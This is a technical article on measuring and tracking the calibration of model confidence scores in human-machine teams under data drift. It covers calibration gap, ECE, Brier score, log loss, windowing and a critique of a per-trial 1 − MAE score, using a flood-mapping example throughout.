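# Evaluating and Calibrating Model Uncertainty in Human-Machine Teams under Data Drift

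## What a model's confidence means in a team, and what drift changes

A human-machine team is a person and a machine-learning model that share a task. The model is usually fast and the person's time is scarce, so the team needs a way to decide which of the model's answers the person should check. One way is to use the confidence that many models output with each answer, a number that should equal the probability that the answer is correct. A team that relies on this number needs it to be accurate at the start and to stay accurate when the data change.

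For example, an analyst might map floods from satellite images. Software divides each image into small tiles, and a model proposes a label for each tile, "water" or "land", with a confidence. The analyst cannot look at thousands of tiles, so she checks only those with confidence below 80% and corrects the wrong labels. The rest go into the map without her review.

### Confidence, accuracy and calibration

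A label is correct when it matches the right answer for its tile. Accuracy is the share of labels that are correct, while confidence applies to a single tile. Uncertainty is one minus confidence, the convention used in *Closed-Loop Uncertainty* (2023), a US Naval Research Laboratory paper about adjusting a model's confidence after each correction from an analyst.

Calibration is the agreement between confidence and correctness: of all the tiles labelled at 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. The calibration gap is average confidence minus accuracy over some group of cases. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, write it as

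$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the confidence attached to answer $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A positive gap means overconfidence and a negative one underconfidence.

An accurate model can still have a large gap between its confidence and its accuracy. Suppose model A labels 1,000 tiles with 99% confidence in each and gets 900 right. Its gap is +9 points. Model B gets only 700 right, but it attaches 90% confidence to 500 tiles (450 of them right) and 50% to the other 500 (250 right), so its gap is zero at both levels. With model A, the analyst opens no tiles, and 100 errors go into the map where the confidences implied ten. With model B, she opens the 500 tiles labeled with 50% confidence and fixes 250 errors, assuming she makes none herself, which leaves 50. The less accurate model produces the better map, but she has to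 check 500 tiles. Opening 500 of model A's tiles at random would also have left about 50 errors, but its confidences gave her no reason to open any.

A gap of zero does not make confidence useful, though. If model A attached 90% to every tile, its gap over the whole batch would vanish and the analyst would still have no idea which tiles to open. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, handle this by defining calibration relative to a grouping of the cases. If $\Phi$ assigns each input $x$ to a group, the model is calibrated for that grouping when the confidence it gives to label $y$ equals the frequency of $y$ within the group:

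$$f_y(x) = P(y \mid \Phi(x))$$

A model that always outputs the base rate of each label passes a calibration test that puts all cases in one group, but only the true probabilities pass if every distinct input has its own group. Machine learning practitioners usually choose a grouping between these extremes, based on the model's confidence.

Confidence scores can also be much too high or too low and still rank cases usefully. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, gave ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis and found that its estimated probabilities of success were much too high. But when a conjecture it resolved was compared with one it did not, the resolved one had the higher probability about 71% of the time. The flood analyst could use scores like that to decide which tiles to open first, but not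 when to stop. Other scores would mislead her. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a case study of six language models guessing authors' ages, found that higher confidence went with more errors for three of the models, so a reviewer who checked only their low-confidence answers would have been checking the ones less likely to be wrong.

How well calibrated current models are depends heavily on the task. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested several models on a small chart-reading quiz. GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini-3.1-Pro had almost the same average confidence, 97.9% and 97.8%, but GPT-5.6-sol was right 97.1% of the time and Gemini 84.3%. (Gemini did worse on the easier questions, so something particular to this quiz may have affected its score.) *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*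 (2026) reports a gap of only 0.1 points between GPT-5.6-sol's confidence and its accuracy at spotting such portraits. Yet a close relative of GPT-5.6-sol was very overconfident about conjectures. Good calibration on one kind of case may therefore not hold when the cases change.

### What the two errors cost

An overconfident model lets mistakes through because the analyst never opens the tiles that contain them, while an underconfident one leads her to check tiles it got right. Both are errors in the model's confidence, whereas over-reliance and under-reliance describe how people respond to its advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice.

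Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested how an AI's miscalibrated confidence affects the accuracy of the people using it. Their 126 participants looked at city photographs and chose among three possible locations, then saw an AI suggestion with a percentage confidence and made a final choice. The AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups of 42, but its average confidence was 60% in the underconfident group, 70% in the calibrated group and 80% in the overconfident group. Participants' accuracy rose by 11.9 percentage points with the calibrated AI, 7.2 points with the overconfident AI and 6.5 points with the underconfident AI. Users of the overconfident AI accepted more wrong advice, while users of the underconfident AI rejected more good advice. Only about 26% of the overconfident group and 29% of the underconfident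 group recognised what was wrong with the confidence scores.

Miscalibrated confidence can waste an analyst's time, as with GRAIT, a tool for tracing shorelines and other outlines on satellite images, which Michael, Acklin and Scheuerman (2020) use as an example in *On Interactive Machine Learning and the Potential of Cognitive Feedback*. GRAIT proposes a few points of the outline per round, using its uncertainty to choose how many so that about two should be wrong. For one lake, three images had the shoreline in roughly the same place and a fourth showed it receded. The model had overfitted to the old position, and its uncertainty was too low. In the paper's illustration, it then places ten points, eight of them wrong. Ten points with two expected mistakes implies a confidence of about 80%, but the accuracy was 20%, and the analyst would have been quicker drawing the line by hand. Underconfidence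 would also waste time. If the model were right 95% of the time but its confidence were 50%, the same rule would offer only four points a round, and the analyst would have to confirm many small batches of mostly correct points.

### Three ways of working together

Where confidence enters the work depends on how the team divides it. Nalisnick and colleagues distinguish three basic arrangements.

In assistance, the person decides and the model advises, as when a radiologist consults computer vision software about a scan. The model's confidence affects the decision only through how the person interprets it, and people can respond to confidence scores in unexpected ways. Nalisnick and colleagues cite two user studies in which better-calibrated scores did not lead to better decisions, so the result of Li and colleagues does not settle the question for assistance.

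In combination, a rule merges two answers. Astronomers have found supernovae this way, by pooling the classifications of volunteers with those of a neural network. One common rule multiplies the model's confidence in each label by how often the person gives her answer when that label is the true one, then rescales the products to sum to one. Suppose the flood analyst calls a tile "land", and her record shows that she says "land" for 80% of land tiles and 20% of water tiles. The model gives "water" 90%. The products are 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for water and 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 for land, so the team's answer is "water", at 69%. If the model's confidence should really have been 60%, the products are 0.12 and 0.32, and the answer is "land". Overconfidence has outvoted her without anyone choosing to trust the model. (The rule also assumes that, once the true label is fixed, her answer and the model's output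 are independent, which is doubtful when both look at the same picture.)

In delegation, either the model or the person decides each case. On online platforms, for example, a model removes obviously prohibited content and people judge the ambiguous posts. Passing a case to the person is called deferral, and the best simple rule is to defer whenever the person is more likely to be right than the model. If the model is overconfident, some cases that should go to the person stay with the model. The flood analyst's 80% cut-off is a crude form of delegation, mixed with some assistance because she sees the proposed label when she opens a tile.

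### What can change

Data drift is any change over time in the data a deployed model encounters. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) notes that some authors use "data drift" only for changes in the inputs and "concept drift" for changes in how answers depend on inputs, but the survey itself calls any change in the distribution concept drift. The narrower meaning of concept drift is more useful for thinking about confidence, because the two kinds of change make confidence unreliable in different ways.

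In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs $P(x)$ changes while $P(y \mid x)$, the relation between input and answer, stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. A model that had learned the true probability for every possible input would stay calibrated, but real models are at best calibrated on average over the mix of cases they were tuned on. Suppose the flood model assigns 90% confidence to every tile and is right on 95% of bright tiles and 70% of dim ones. With four bright tiles to each dim one, its accuracy is 90%, which matches its confidence. In winter the proportions reverse, and accuracy drops to 75% while confidence stays at 90%.

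Drift can also change how common each label is, $P(y)$, while the tiles within each label look the same as before. This is called label shift, or prior probability shift. Suppose half the training tiles were water, and a certain greyish texture is four times as common on water as on land. The model correctly gives a tile with this texture an 80% chance of being water. In the dry season only one tile in ten is water, so by Bayes' rule the chance falls to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.9), about 31%, but the model still outputs 80%. Label shift is hard to tell apart from covariate shift using the images alone, because having fewer water tiles also changes the mix of images. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) calls the difference subtle.

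Concept drift is a change in $P(y \mid x)$. Lamaakal (2026), in *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions*, gives a clear example in which a bank lowers its threshold for suspicious transactions from 5,000 to 3,000. A payment of 4,000 now has a different correct label, though nothing about the payment has changed. The model computes its answer and confidence from the input, so it gives the same answer with the same confidence, and the answer is now wrong. Of all the types of drift, this is the most certain to leave confidence high while accuracy falls. If the inputs look the same as before, the confidences will too. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) points out that nobody can therefore detect pure concept drift without some correct answers to compare against.

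Language models have a similar problem with facts that go out of date. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) asked six open models who held various posts, such as the coach of a football club, and tested whether standard signals of uncertainty and correctness could identify the facts that had changed since training. These signals did about as well as chance. A detector trained on the models' internal activations did much better, so the activations contained information about which facts had changed, but the models' confidence did not reflect it. The models were small and fairly old, with training data ending between 2022 and 2024.

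Real cases do not always fit neatly into one type of drift. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* considers a model that learned to predict deaths from COVID-19 before there was a vaccine and would badly overestimate the risk afterwards. The article calls this data shift, but if the patients' records leave out vaccination, the same record now goes with a lower risk, which is concept drift. Conversely, the "concept drift" in *Closed-Loop Uncertainty* is largely a change in the inputs, because it consists mostly of noise added to the curves that the user looks at, while the user's preference stays constant within a run.

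Hinder and colleagues also classify drift by its timing. It can be abrupt, incremental (a smooth change from old to new), gradual (old and new cases alternate for a while), or recurring (for example, with the seasons).

People also learn how to interpret a model's confidence. In the experiment in *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants predicted from an AI's confidence alone whether its answer was correct, and they got steadily better at it, even when high confidence signalled low accuracy. This learning helps until someone recalibrates the model. An analyst who has learned to read 95% as "perhaps 75%" will then keep discounting a figure that has become accurate. The effect of a change of staff depends on what makes an answer right. If the right answer is a matter of fact, a careless new analyst lowers the team's accuracy but doesn't change the model's calibration. If the right answer is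 whatever the analyst prefers, as in the Naval Research Laboratory's task, bringing in an analyst with different preferences is a form of concept drift.

### Cold start, noise and ignorance

A model makes a cold start when it begins work with no training data. With so little evidence, its confidence estimates are poor and can easily be too low. In the opening phase of the *Closed-Loop Uncertainty* experiment, the model placed every marker correctly, but the standard confidence model's estimates were well below 100%. The team also starts with little evidence about its own calibration. If ten checks find the model right eight times, the model's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere between 44% and 97%. The same applies to a new colleague. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a review, includes an example where the system has modelled an operator for two weeks and has little calibration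 data for them.

A model's uncertainty can be epistemic, meaning it comes from a lack of knowledge, or aleatoric, meaning it comes from noise in the data. If cloud hides half of a tile, the uncertainty is aleatoric, and more training won't remove it. If a tile shows mangrove swamp and the model was trained only on farmland, the uncertainty is epistemic, and a few labelled swamps would reduce it. The analyst would like to know which kind she is looking at, because she may not be able to identify the cloudy tile either, whereas her answer on the swamp improves the model. A single confidence number does not separate the two, a limitation that *Closed-Loop Uncertainty* accepts in order to have something that can be tested. Drift mostly adds epistemic uncertainty, but the model may compute its confidence as if the swamp were an unusual field.

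### Learning from each correction

In most deployments, the correct answers arrive late or never. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026), a paper on maintaining models in production, therefore uses one clock for incoming data and a second, slower clock for everything that requires correct answers, including accuracy and calibration.

Interactive machine learning updates the model while the analyst works. In the loop Michael and colleagues describe, the model presents a manageable set of guesses, the analyst confirms or corrects each one, and the model trains on the result at once before presenting the next set. This lets such systems start without prior training data. GRAIT started this way and placed 84% of its points correctly across four sets of four images. *AI, Meet Human* (2024), a survey of hybrid decision systems, gives systems with this kind of two-way exchange their own category,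 "Learning Together".

Most work on the loop uses corrections to improve the answers, but each correction also provides the confidence the model gave and whether it was right, which are the $p_i$ and $y_i$ in the formula for the calibration gap. If the last 24 verified tiles had an average confidence of 95% and 18 were correct, the recent gap is +20 points, and the system can lower its next confidences without knowing what sort of drift caused the gap. Closed-loop uncertainty, the Naval Research Laboratory's method, is a more elaborate version of this idea. The adjustment always comes after the damage has begun, because the analyst must first make the corrections that reveal the gap, and Michael and colleagues worry that an overloaded analyst will give up on the tool before then.

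GRAIT's user verifies every point, so the record covers all levels of confidence. The flood analyst opens only the tiles below 80% confidence, so her corrections give no direct evidence about the tiles above it, where an overconfident model's errors accumulate. Unless she also opens a random sample of those tiles (a random audit), her record won't show the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy there, however large it grows.

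## Measuring calibration over time

Each answer the analyst checks adds a confidence $p_i$ and an outcome $y_i$ (1 for right, 0 for wrong) to her record. The calibration gap is the simplest summary of this record. Four other summaries are standard, and each omits some information. None of these summaries depends on the order of the answers, so a team tracking calibration over time also has to choose which answers to include each time it computes one.

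### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A reliability diagram sorts answers into bins by confidence (0–10%, 10–20% and so on) and plots two averages for each bin $B_m$, confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical:

$$\mathrm{conf}(B_m)=\frac{1}{|B_m|}\sum_{i\in B_m}p_i, \qquad \mathrm{acc}(B_m)=\frac{1}{|B_m|}\sum_{i\in B_m}y_i$$

On a reliability diagram, a calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal and an overconfident model's points lie below it. Unless the diagram also shows counts, a point that is based on four answers looks the same as one based on four thousand.

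Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of answers $|B_m|$ in each bin. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) gives the usual formula:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

In the earlier example of 1,000 flood tiles, model A (99% confidence, 90% accuracy) has an ECE of 0.09 and model B has an ECE of 0. The absolute value removes the sign, so the analyst cannot tell from ECE alone whether she is checking too few tiles or too many.

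Binning can hide miscalibration because opposite errors inside a bin cancel, as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out. Suppose half the answers in a bin have 82% confidence and are right 90% of the time, and the other half have 88% confidence and are right 80% of the time. The bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 85%, so it appears perfectly calibrated. Narrower bins would separate the two halves, but each bin would hold fewer answers, making its measured accuracy noisier. With ten answers per bin and a true accuracy of 80%, a perfectly calibrated model would still show an ECE of about 0.10 from chance alone. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves that a squared version of the measure has this kind of bias, and that the bias becomes negligible when there are few bins compared with the number of answers.

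Measured ECE depends on sample size, which matters under drift because a team usually has far fewer recent answers than validation items. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) drew repeated samples from one dataset of 771 items. The average ECE was 0.263 with 50 items and 0.240 with 500, and its standard deviation fell from 0.038 to 0.008. The 500-item samples overlapped heavily, so ECE would vary more across independent samples of that size. A team that compared last week's 50 answers with a validation set of 500 could find a higher ECE even if calibration had not changed.

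Kipnis (2026), in *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, derives a limit on the number of bins. If $n$ is the number of cases, $\epsilon$ the size of the calibration error to detect, and $R$ the acceptable sum of the false-alarm and miss probabilities, then

$$N_{\max}=\left\lfloor\frac{n^2\epsilon^4}{8\,[\Phi^{-1}(1-R/2)]^2}\right\rfloor$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With 5,000 cases, an error of 0.127 and $R=0.1$, the limit is 303 bins. Because $n$ enters as a square, 500 cases would support only three bins, and 100 cases would not support even one. The formula is a large-sample result for forecasts of continuous quantities, so it is only a rough guide for confidence in labels, but it does suggest that a ten-bin diagram of last week's corrections is mostly noise.

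Language models use few distinct confidence values, which can make their ECE sensitive to the number of bins. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that GPT-5.2's confidence in its answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, clustered at values such as 90, 95 and 100, and that going from 10 bins to 20 changed the ECE by up to about 13% of its value. When there are only a handful of values, grouping answers by their exact confidence avoids the problem. ECESweep instead increases the number of bins as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. It would be a poor choice for a model that makes more errors when it is more confident, because the sweep would stop at a single bin and hide that pattern.

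Even a perfect estimate of ECE would not measure whether confidence is useful. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, give an extreme case. Suppose the true probabilities of a set of events lie between 1/3 and 2/3 and average 1/2. A forecaster who always gives 0.5 has an ECE close to zero. Without binning, one who gives each event's true probability has an ECE of at least 1/3, because each probability occurs only once and its "accuracy" is therefore 0 or 1. They also prove that, on previously known calibration measures, replacing all of a model's confidences with their average never makes the result worse. They propose an alternative that, in expectation, only the true probabilities minimise. It splits the answers at a random confidence level, adds up $p_i-y_i$ on each side, squares the two sums, and averages over all possible splits.

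### Brier score and log loss

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

The Brier score needs no bins, and lower scores are better. The version here uses only the confidence in the chosen answer. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) uses the probabilities of all the labels, so Brier scores from different papers may not be comparable.

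If every answer in group $g$ has the same confidence $p_g$ and the group's accuracy is $a_g$, the score splits exactly into two parts:

$$\mathrm{BS}=\sum_g\frac{n_g}{n}(p_g-a_g)^2+\sum_g\frac{n_g}{n}\,a_g(1-a_g)$$

The left-hand sum is calibration error. The right-hand sum, called refinement, is small when the groups separate right answers from wrong ones. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) notes that the two are in tension because more informative confidences are harder to keep calibrated. Model A's Brier score is 0.0081 + 0.09 = 0.098, and model B's is 0 + 0.17 = 0.17. Model A scores better because it is more accurate, although the analyst produced a better map with model B. The score does not depend on the 80% cut-off she uses to decide whether to open a tile.

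Log loss is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened:

$$\mathrm{LL}=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[y_i\ln p_i+(1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\bigr]$$

Log loss multiplied by $-n$, where $n$ is the number of predictions, is the logarithm of the kind of likelihood that *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2025) uses to build an alarm for lost calibration. Log loss differs from the Brier score mainly in penalizing wrong answers given with extreme confidence more heavily. Model A has a log loss of 0.47 and model B 0.51. If model A's confidence rose from 99% to 99.9% with no change in its answers, its Brier score would hardly move (from 0.098 to 0.100), but its log loss would rise to 0.69. One wrong answer at 100% confidence makes the log loss infinite. If a model often outputs 100%,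 the evaluator therefore has to cap confidence at some value such as 99.9%, and the result then depends on the cap.

Only the true probabilities minimise the expected value of either score, which makes both scores "proper". *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) gives the general split of proper scores into calibration and refinement. Under drift, a worse total can therefore reflect worse calibration, worse refinement or both. A perfectly calibrated model has a Brier score of 0.09 when all its answers are 90% likely to be right and 0.25 when they are all 50% likely. If cloud makes the tiles harder and the model's confidence falls by the right amount, the Brier score gets worse while calibration stays perfect.

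### How pooling hides drift

Suppose a model gives 200 answers, all at 80% confidence. It gets 95 of the first 100 right, then conditions change and it gets 65 of the next 100 right. Its overall accuracy is 80%, so the pooled gap (confidence minus accuracy) is zero, and so is the pooled ECE. But the gap was −0.15 in the first half and +0.15 in the second. This change is very unlikely to be due to chance, because the two accuracies differ by 0.30 and the standard error of that difference is about 0.05.

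The Brier score for the 200 answers is 0.16 however one groups them, but the grouping changes how much of that score counts as calibration error. If all the answers form one group, calibration error is zero and the whole 0.16 looks like unavoidable uncertainty. Splitting the record at answer 100 gives 0.0225 of calibration error and 0.1375 of refinement. Because calibration always depends on how one groups the cases, evaluating a model in use has to include grouping them by time.

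*Beyond P-Values* (Chakraborty, 2026) defines a time-indexed expected calibration error (ECE) for medical models as the average distance between the predicted and true probabilities at time $t$. The paper illustrates this with a simulated 12-month deployment in which the outcome gradually changed in frequency. The ECE rose from 0.02 to 0.12, beginning after month 4, while the area under the ROC curve (the chance that a patient with the outcome gets a higher score than one without it) stayed near 0.83. The simulation is not evidence of how often this happens, but it shows why a ranking measure is a poor monitor for a team with a fixed cut-off, since predicted probabilities can become inaccurate even when the model still ranks cases well.

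The true probability that an answer at time $t$ is correct is unobservable, because a single answer is either right or wrong. Estimating it requires averaging, in practice over either recent answers from one stream or answers given at the same step in many parallel runs.

### Averaging over recent answers

A deployed team has one stream of cases. Models on a stream are usually evaluated by test-then-train, or prequential, evaluation, in which the model answers each case before learning from the correct answer. Haug et al. (2022), in *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams*, note that the results are rather pessimistic because they include the poor answers from the start of training, and that forgetting old results reduces this effect.

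A sliding window forgets by averaging only the last $W$ checked answers:

$$G_W(t)=\frac{1}{W}\sum_{i=t-W+1}^{t}(p_i-y_i)$$

At an accuracy of 80%, the standard error of this gap is about 0.08 with 25 answers, 0.04 with 100 and 0.02 with 400, so halving it takes four times as many answers. Longer windows also respond later to a change. In the stream of 200, a 100-answer window at answer 150 contains 50 answers from before the change and 50 from after it. Its expected gap is therefore zero, which repeats the pooling error when the analyst most needs a warning. A 20-answer window contains only answers from after the change by answer 120, but its standard error is then about 0.11, so a true gap of +0.15 could easily appear as +0.04 or +0.26.

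Exponential fading is the main alternative. Each new answer gets a weight of $1-\alpha$ and everything older shrinks by a factor of $\alpha$:

$$G_\alpha(t)=\alpha\,G_\alpha(t-1)+(1-\alpha)(p_t-y_t)$$

Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, derive the properties of fading for tables of correct and predicted labels, and the same weights apply to the gap. The length of the memory matters more than the choice between fading and a window. If the answers are independent, fading is as noisy as a window of $(1+\alpha)/(1-\alpha)$ answers, which is 99 for $\alpha=0.98$. When accuracy changes at a steady rate, a fading average with that $\alpha$ and a window of 99 both lag the true accuracy by 49 answers. After an abrupt change, fading gets halfway to the new level in about 34 answers and the window in about 50. After 99 answers,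 the window has dropped all the old data, but 13.5% of the faded average still comes from before the change.

These error estimates assume that the answers are independent, but mistakes often come in clusters, as when forty tiles come from one hazy image. Prati and de Faria measured the effect for a fixed classifier with $\alpha=0.98$. On Elec2, a much-used stream of electricity market data, the variance of the faded error rate was nine times what independence would give, which leaves the equivalent of about 11 answers instead of 99. On Airlines, a stream of flight delays, the estimated factor was only 1.04. (Some of the Elec2 figure may be real drift, which they did not separate from clustering.)

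Delays also reduce the number of known outcomes in the window. If outcomes arrive 60 cases late, a 100-case window contains only 40 of them, all from its older end. Prati and de Faria fill in missing outcomes with the model's own calibrated probabilities until the real ones arrive. This can help estimate accuracy, but it cannot test calibration, because an outcome filled in with the model's own confidence adds exactly zero to the gap between confidence and accuracy.

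A window may also contain no answers from the group that matters. If a share $q$ of cases falls in some confidence band and the cases are independent, a window of $W$ cases misses the band with probability $(1-q)^W$, or about 8% for a 5% band and a window of 50. Clustering makes a miss far more likely. In a simulation by Prati and de Faria, classes that made up about 8% of a stream but arrived in bursts were absent from a 60-case window 58% of the time, while the formula gives less than 1%.

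### Averaging over parallel runs

Many parallel runs make it possible to measure calibration at each step without using old answers. If $R$ teams go through the same kind of sequence from the same starting point, the accuracy at step $t$ is the share of the $R$ models that are right at that step, and the gap is their average confidence minus that share. An abrupt change at step 8 appears in full at step 8. This method takes $R$ times as much work and requires a repeatable situation, so it suits laboratories and simulators. A deployed team has only one history. Treating 30 regional offices that use the same model as 30 runs could hide drift just as pooling over time does, because drift would reach the offices at different times.

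In *Closed-Loop Uncertainty*, Bishof, Scheuerman and Michael describe a Naval Research Laboratory protocol that uses parallel runs. They compare judging a confidence model on one run to judging whether a coin is fair from one flip. For the task, they chose marking where a curve turns low because it was simple and easy to generate in quantity but still needed a person's judgement.

Each trial shows a curve of 100 evenly spaced points that falls from near 1 towards 0 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1. The person marks the point where the signal changes from high to low, and that mark counts as the correct answer. The exact point depends on the person's preference, which can differ between runs but should stay the same within one. In most runs the marks tend to fall where the curve passes 0.5, but in about a fifth they fall where it is around 0.75.

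A run has five phases of seven trials, 35 in all, and the curves become more complex:

- In phase I the curve is a square wave that drops at a random point between 0.2 and 0.8.
- In phase II it is a smooth S-shaped decline, $y=1/(1+e^{k(x-x_0)})$, with a random midpoint $x_0$ and steepness $k$.
- Phase III adds random noise to scattered points.
- Phase IV adds it to random stretches of the curve.
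- Phase V adds it to the whole curve.

The 30 runs contain 1,050 trials in total, and the machine begins each run from a cold start. In every trial it places its own mark, a separate model attaches a confidence to that mark, and the person's mark then becomes training data. The classifier that places the machine's marks uses only the six most recent trials, because older ones made it worse in the later phases.

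The machine's mark is correct if it lies within a tolerance $T$ of the person's. The paper repeats the evaluation for ten tolerances from 0.02 to 0.20, and accuracy rises from 47.1% at the strictest to 83.2% at 0.10 and 92.3% at the loosest. The loosest tolerance is very easy to meet. In phase I, a machine that ignored the curve and always marked the middle would be within 0.20 of the drop two thirds of the time. Varying the tolerance still tests confidence at different levels of accuracy without collecting new data.

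According to the paper's appendix, an analyst placed the marks before the experiment, and the machine then worked through the recorded answers. Replaying a record allows every confidence model to be compared on the same curves and corrections. But the analyst placed the marks without seeing the machine's confidence, so the protocol cannot measure whether confidence changed what the person did, how long it took, or how good the joint answer was. It tests a model that learns from human answers, which is only part of a human-machine team.

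The paper also leaves two details unclear that affect how much to trust the averages. Its methods section refers to users with different preferences, while the appendix describes 30 thresholds placed by "an analyst". If one person made all the marks, the 30 runs contain less human variety than runs with 30 different users would. The researchers also chose settings, including how much of the past the method's reward covers, by taking the values that scored highest across all trials and runs. They describe no separate runs for the final evaluation, so the scores probably overstate the tuned method's performance somewhat.

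### The 1 − MAE(t) score and its weakness

The paper scores confidence separately at each trial. If $P_t$ is the machine's accuracy at trial $t$ across the $R=30$ runs, and $c_{r,t}$ is the confidence in run $r$, then

$$1-\mathrm{MAE}(t)=1-\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\bigl|P_t-c_{r,t}\bigr|$$

MAE stands for mean absolute error. A score of 1 means that every confidence equals the accuracy at that trial. Because the score takes absolute values before averaging over time, early underconfidence cannot cancel later overconfidence. A model like the one in the 200-answer example, with 80% confidence throughout, would score 0.85 before and after the change.

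The score compares each confidence with the accuracy across all 30 runs, rather than with whether that particular mark was right, so it can penalize a model for distinguishing right marks from wrong ones. Suppose accuracy at some trial is 50%. A model that gives a confidence of 1 whenever its mark is right and 0 whenever it is wrong scores 0.5, because every value is 0.5 away from $P_t$. A model that gives 0.5 in every run scores a perfect 1. Even a model that gives 0.9 in every run, which is badly overconfident, scores 0.6, higher than the first model.

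| Confidence, when accuracy is 50% | Calibration gap | Brier score (lower is better) | Log loss (lower is better) | 1 − MAE(t) (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 when right, 0 when wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 1 |
| Always 0.9 | +0.4 | 0.41 | 1.20 | 0.6 |

A model that reports 100% confidence when it is right and 0% when it is wrong scores $1-2P_t(1-P_t)$, which is 0.82 at 90% accuracy, while a model that always reports $P_t$ scores 1 at any accuracy. The problem also arises with less perfect confidence, since some curves are harder than others and the curves differ from run to run. Suppose half the curves at a given trial allow 95% accuracy and half allow only 65%, so that overall accuracy is 80%. A model that reports the correct 95% and 65% scores 0.85, and a model that reports 80% for every curve scores 1. The Brier score, where lower is better,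 ranks them correctly, at 0.1375 and 0.16. Therefore, 1 − MAE(t) can give a higher score to the model that is less useful to an analyst who uses confidence to decide what to check.

The flaw matters less when all the confidences lie on the same side of $P_t$, because the mean absolute error then equals the size of the calibration gap and the score measures calibration at that trial correctly. The paper's standard confidence model tends to be underconfident, so a real gap accounts for much of its low scores. The published averages cannot show how much of the remaining difference between models comes from closing the gap and how much from making the confidences more alike. Brier scores for each trial would help separate the two, and they can be computed from the recorded confidences and outcomes.

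An error measure and one minus that measure are also easy to confuse. Scheuerman, Bishof and Michael (2023), in *Modeled Cognitive Feedback to Calibrate Uncertainty for Interactive Learning*, used the same task to test whether simulated eye-movement timings improved a confidence model. Their table gives the new model a higher "MAE" in all five phases, which would make it worse, but their text describes it as better in the later trials. The table probably contains 1 − MAE. That would also explain why the standard model's lowest value, 0.287, is for phase I, where *Closed-Loop Uncertainty* reports that it did especially badly.

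Thirty runs are also few for judging a single trial. The standard error of $P_t$ is $\sqrt{P_t(1-P_t)/R}$, or about 0.09 at 50% accuracy and 0.05 at 90%. If the true accuracy is 50%, the measured value will usually fall between 32% and 68%. Even a model that always reports the true accuracy of 50% would score only about 0.93 on average, because the measured accuracy varies around 50%. Comparisons between two confidence models are more precise than these figures suggest, because both models are scored against the same machine marks, with the same error in $P_t$. Averaging over the seven trials of a phase also reduces the error, but by less than 210 independent trials would, because each run's trials share a person and overlapping training data.

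### Choosing metrics, windows and sample sizes

The following procedure uses the flood analyst's 80% cut-off as its example.

1. Start with the groups that affect decisions. The analyst needs the gap above 80% confidence, where errors go into the map unseen, and the gap below it, where she spends her time. Two groups are enough unless there are thousands of checked answers. The upper group needs a random audit.

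2. Report the signed gap for each group together with the Brier score. The gap shows the direction of the error, and the Brier score shows whether confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones. Add log loss if near-certain mistakes are especially costly, and state the cap on confidence. If ECE is necessary for comparison with other work, keep the bins and the number of answers the same at every date.

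3. Choose the smallest gap $d$ that would change what the team does. To have about an 80% chance of detecting it in a single test at the usual 5% level, the group needs roughly $8a(1-a)/d^2$ independent answers, where $a$ is the expected accuracy. At 80% accuracy, that is about 130 answers for a gap of 0.10 and about 510 for a gap of 0.05.

4. Increase that number if mistakes come in clusters. Auditing tiles from many different images is better than auditing many tiles from one. If the record is long enough, compare how much the window's average really varies with what independence predicts. On a stream like Elec2 the required number would be about nine times larger.

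5. Turn the number into time. If the analyst audits 26 high-confidence tiles a day, 130 answers take five days, and the average answer in the window is two or three days old. If that is too slow, she can audit more tiles or accept that only a larger gap will be visible. A short window beside the long one gives an earlier but noisier view. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes a clinical monitor that adapts its window to the data instead.

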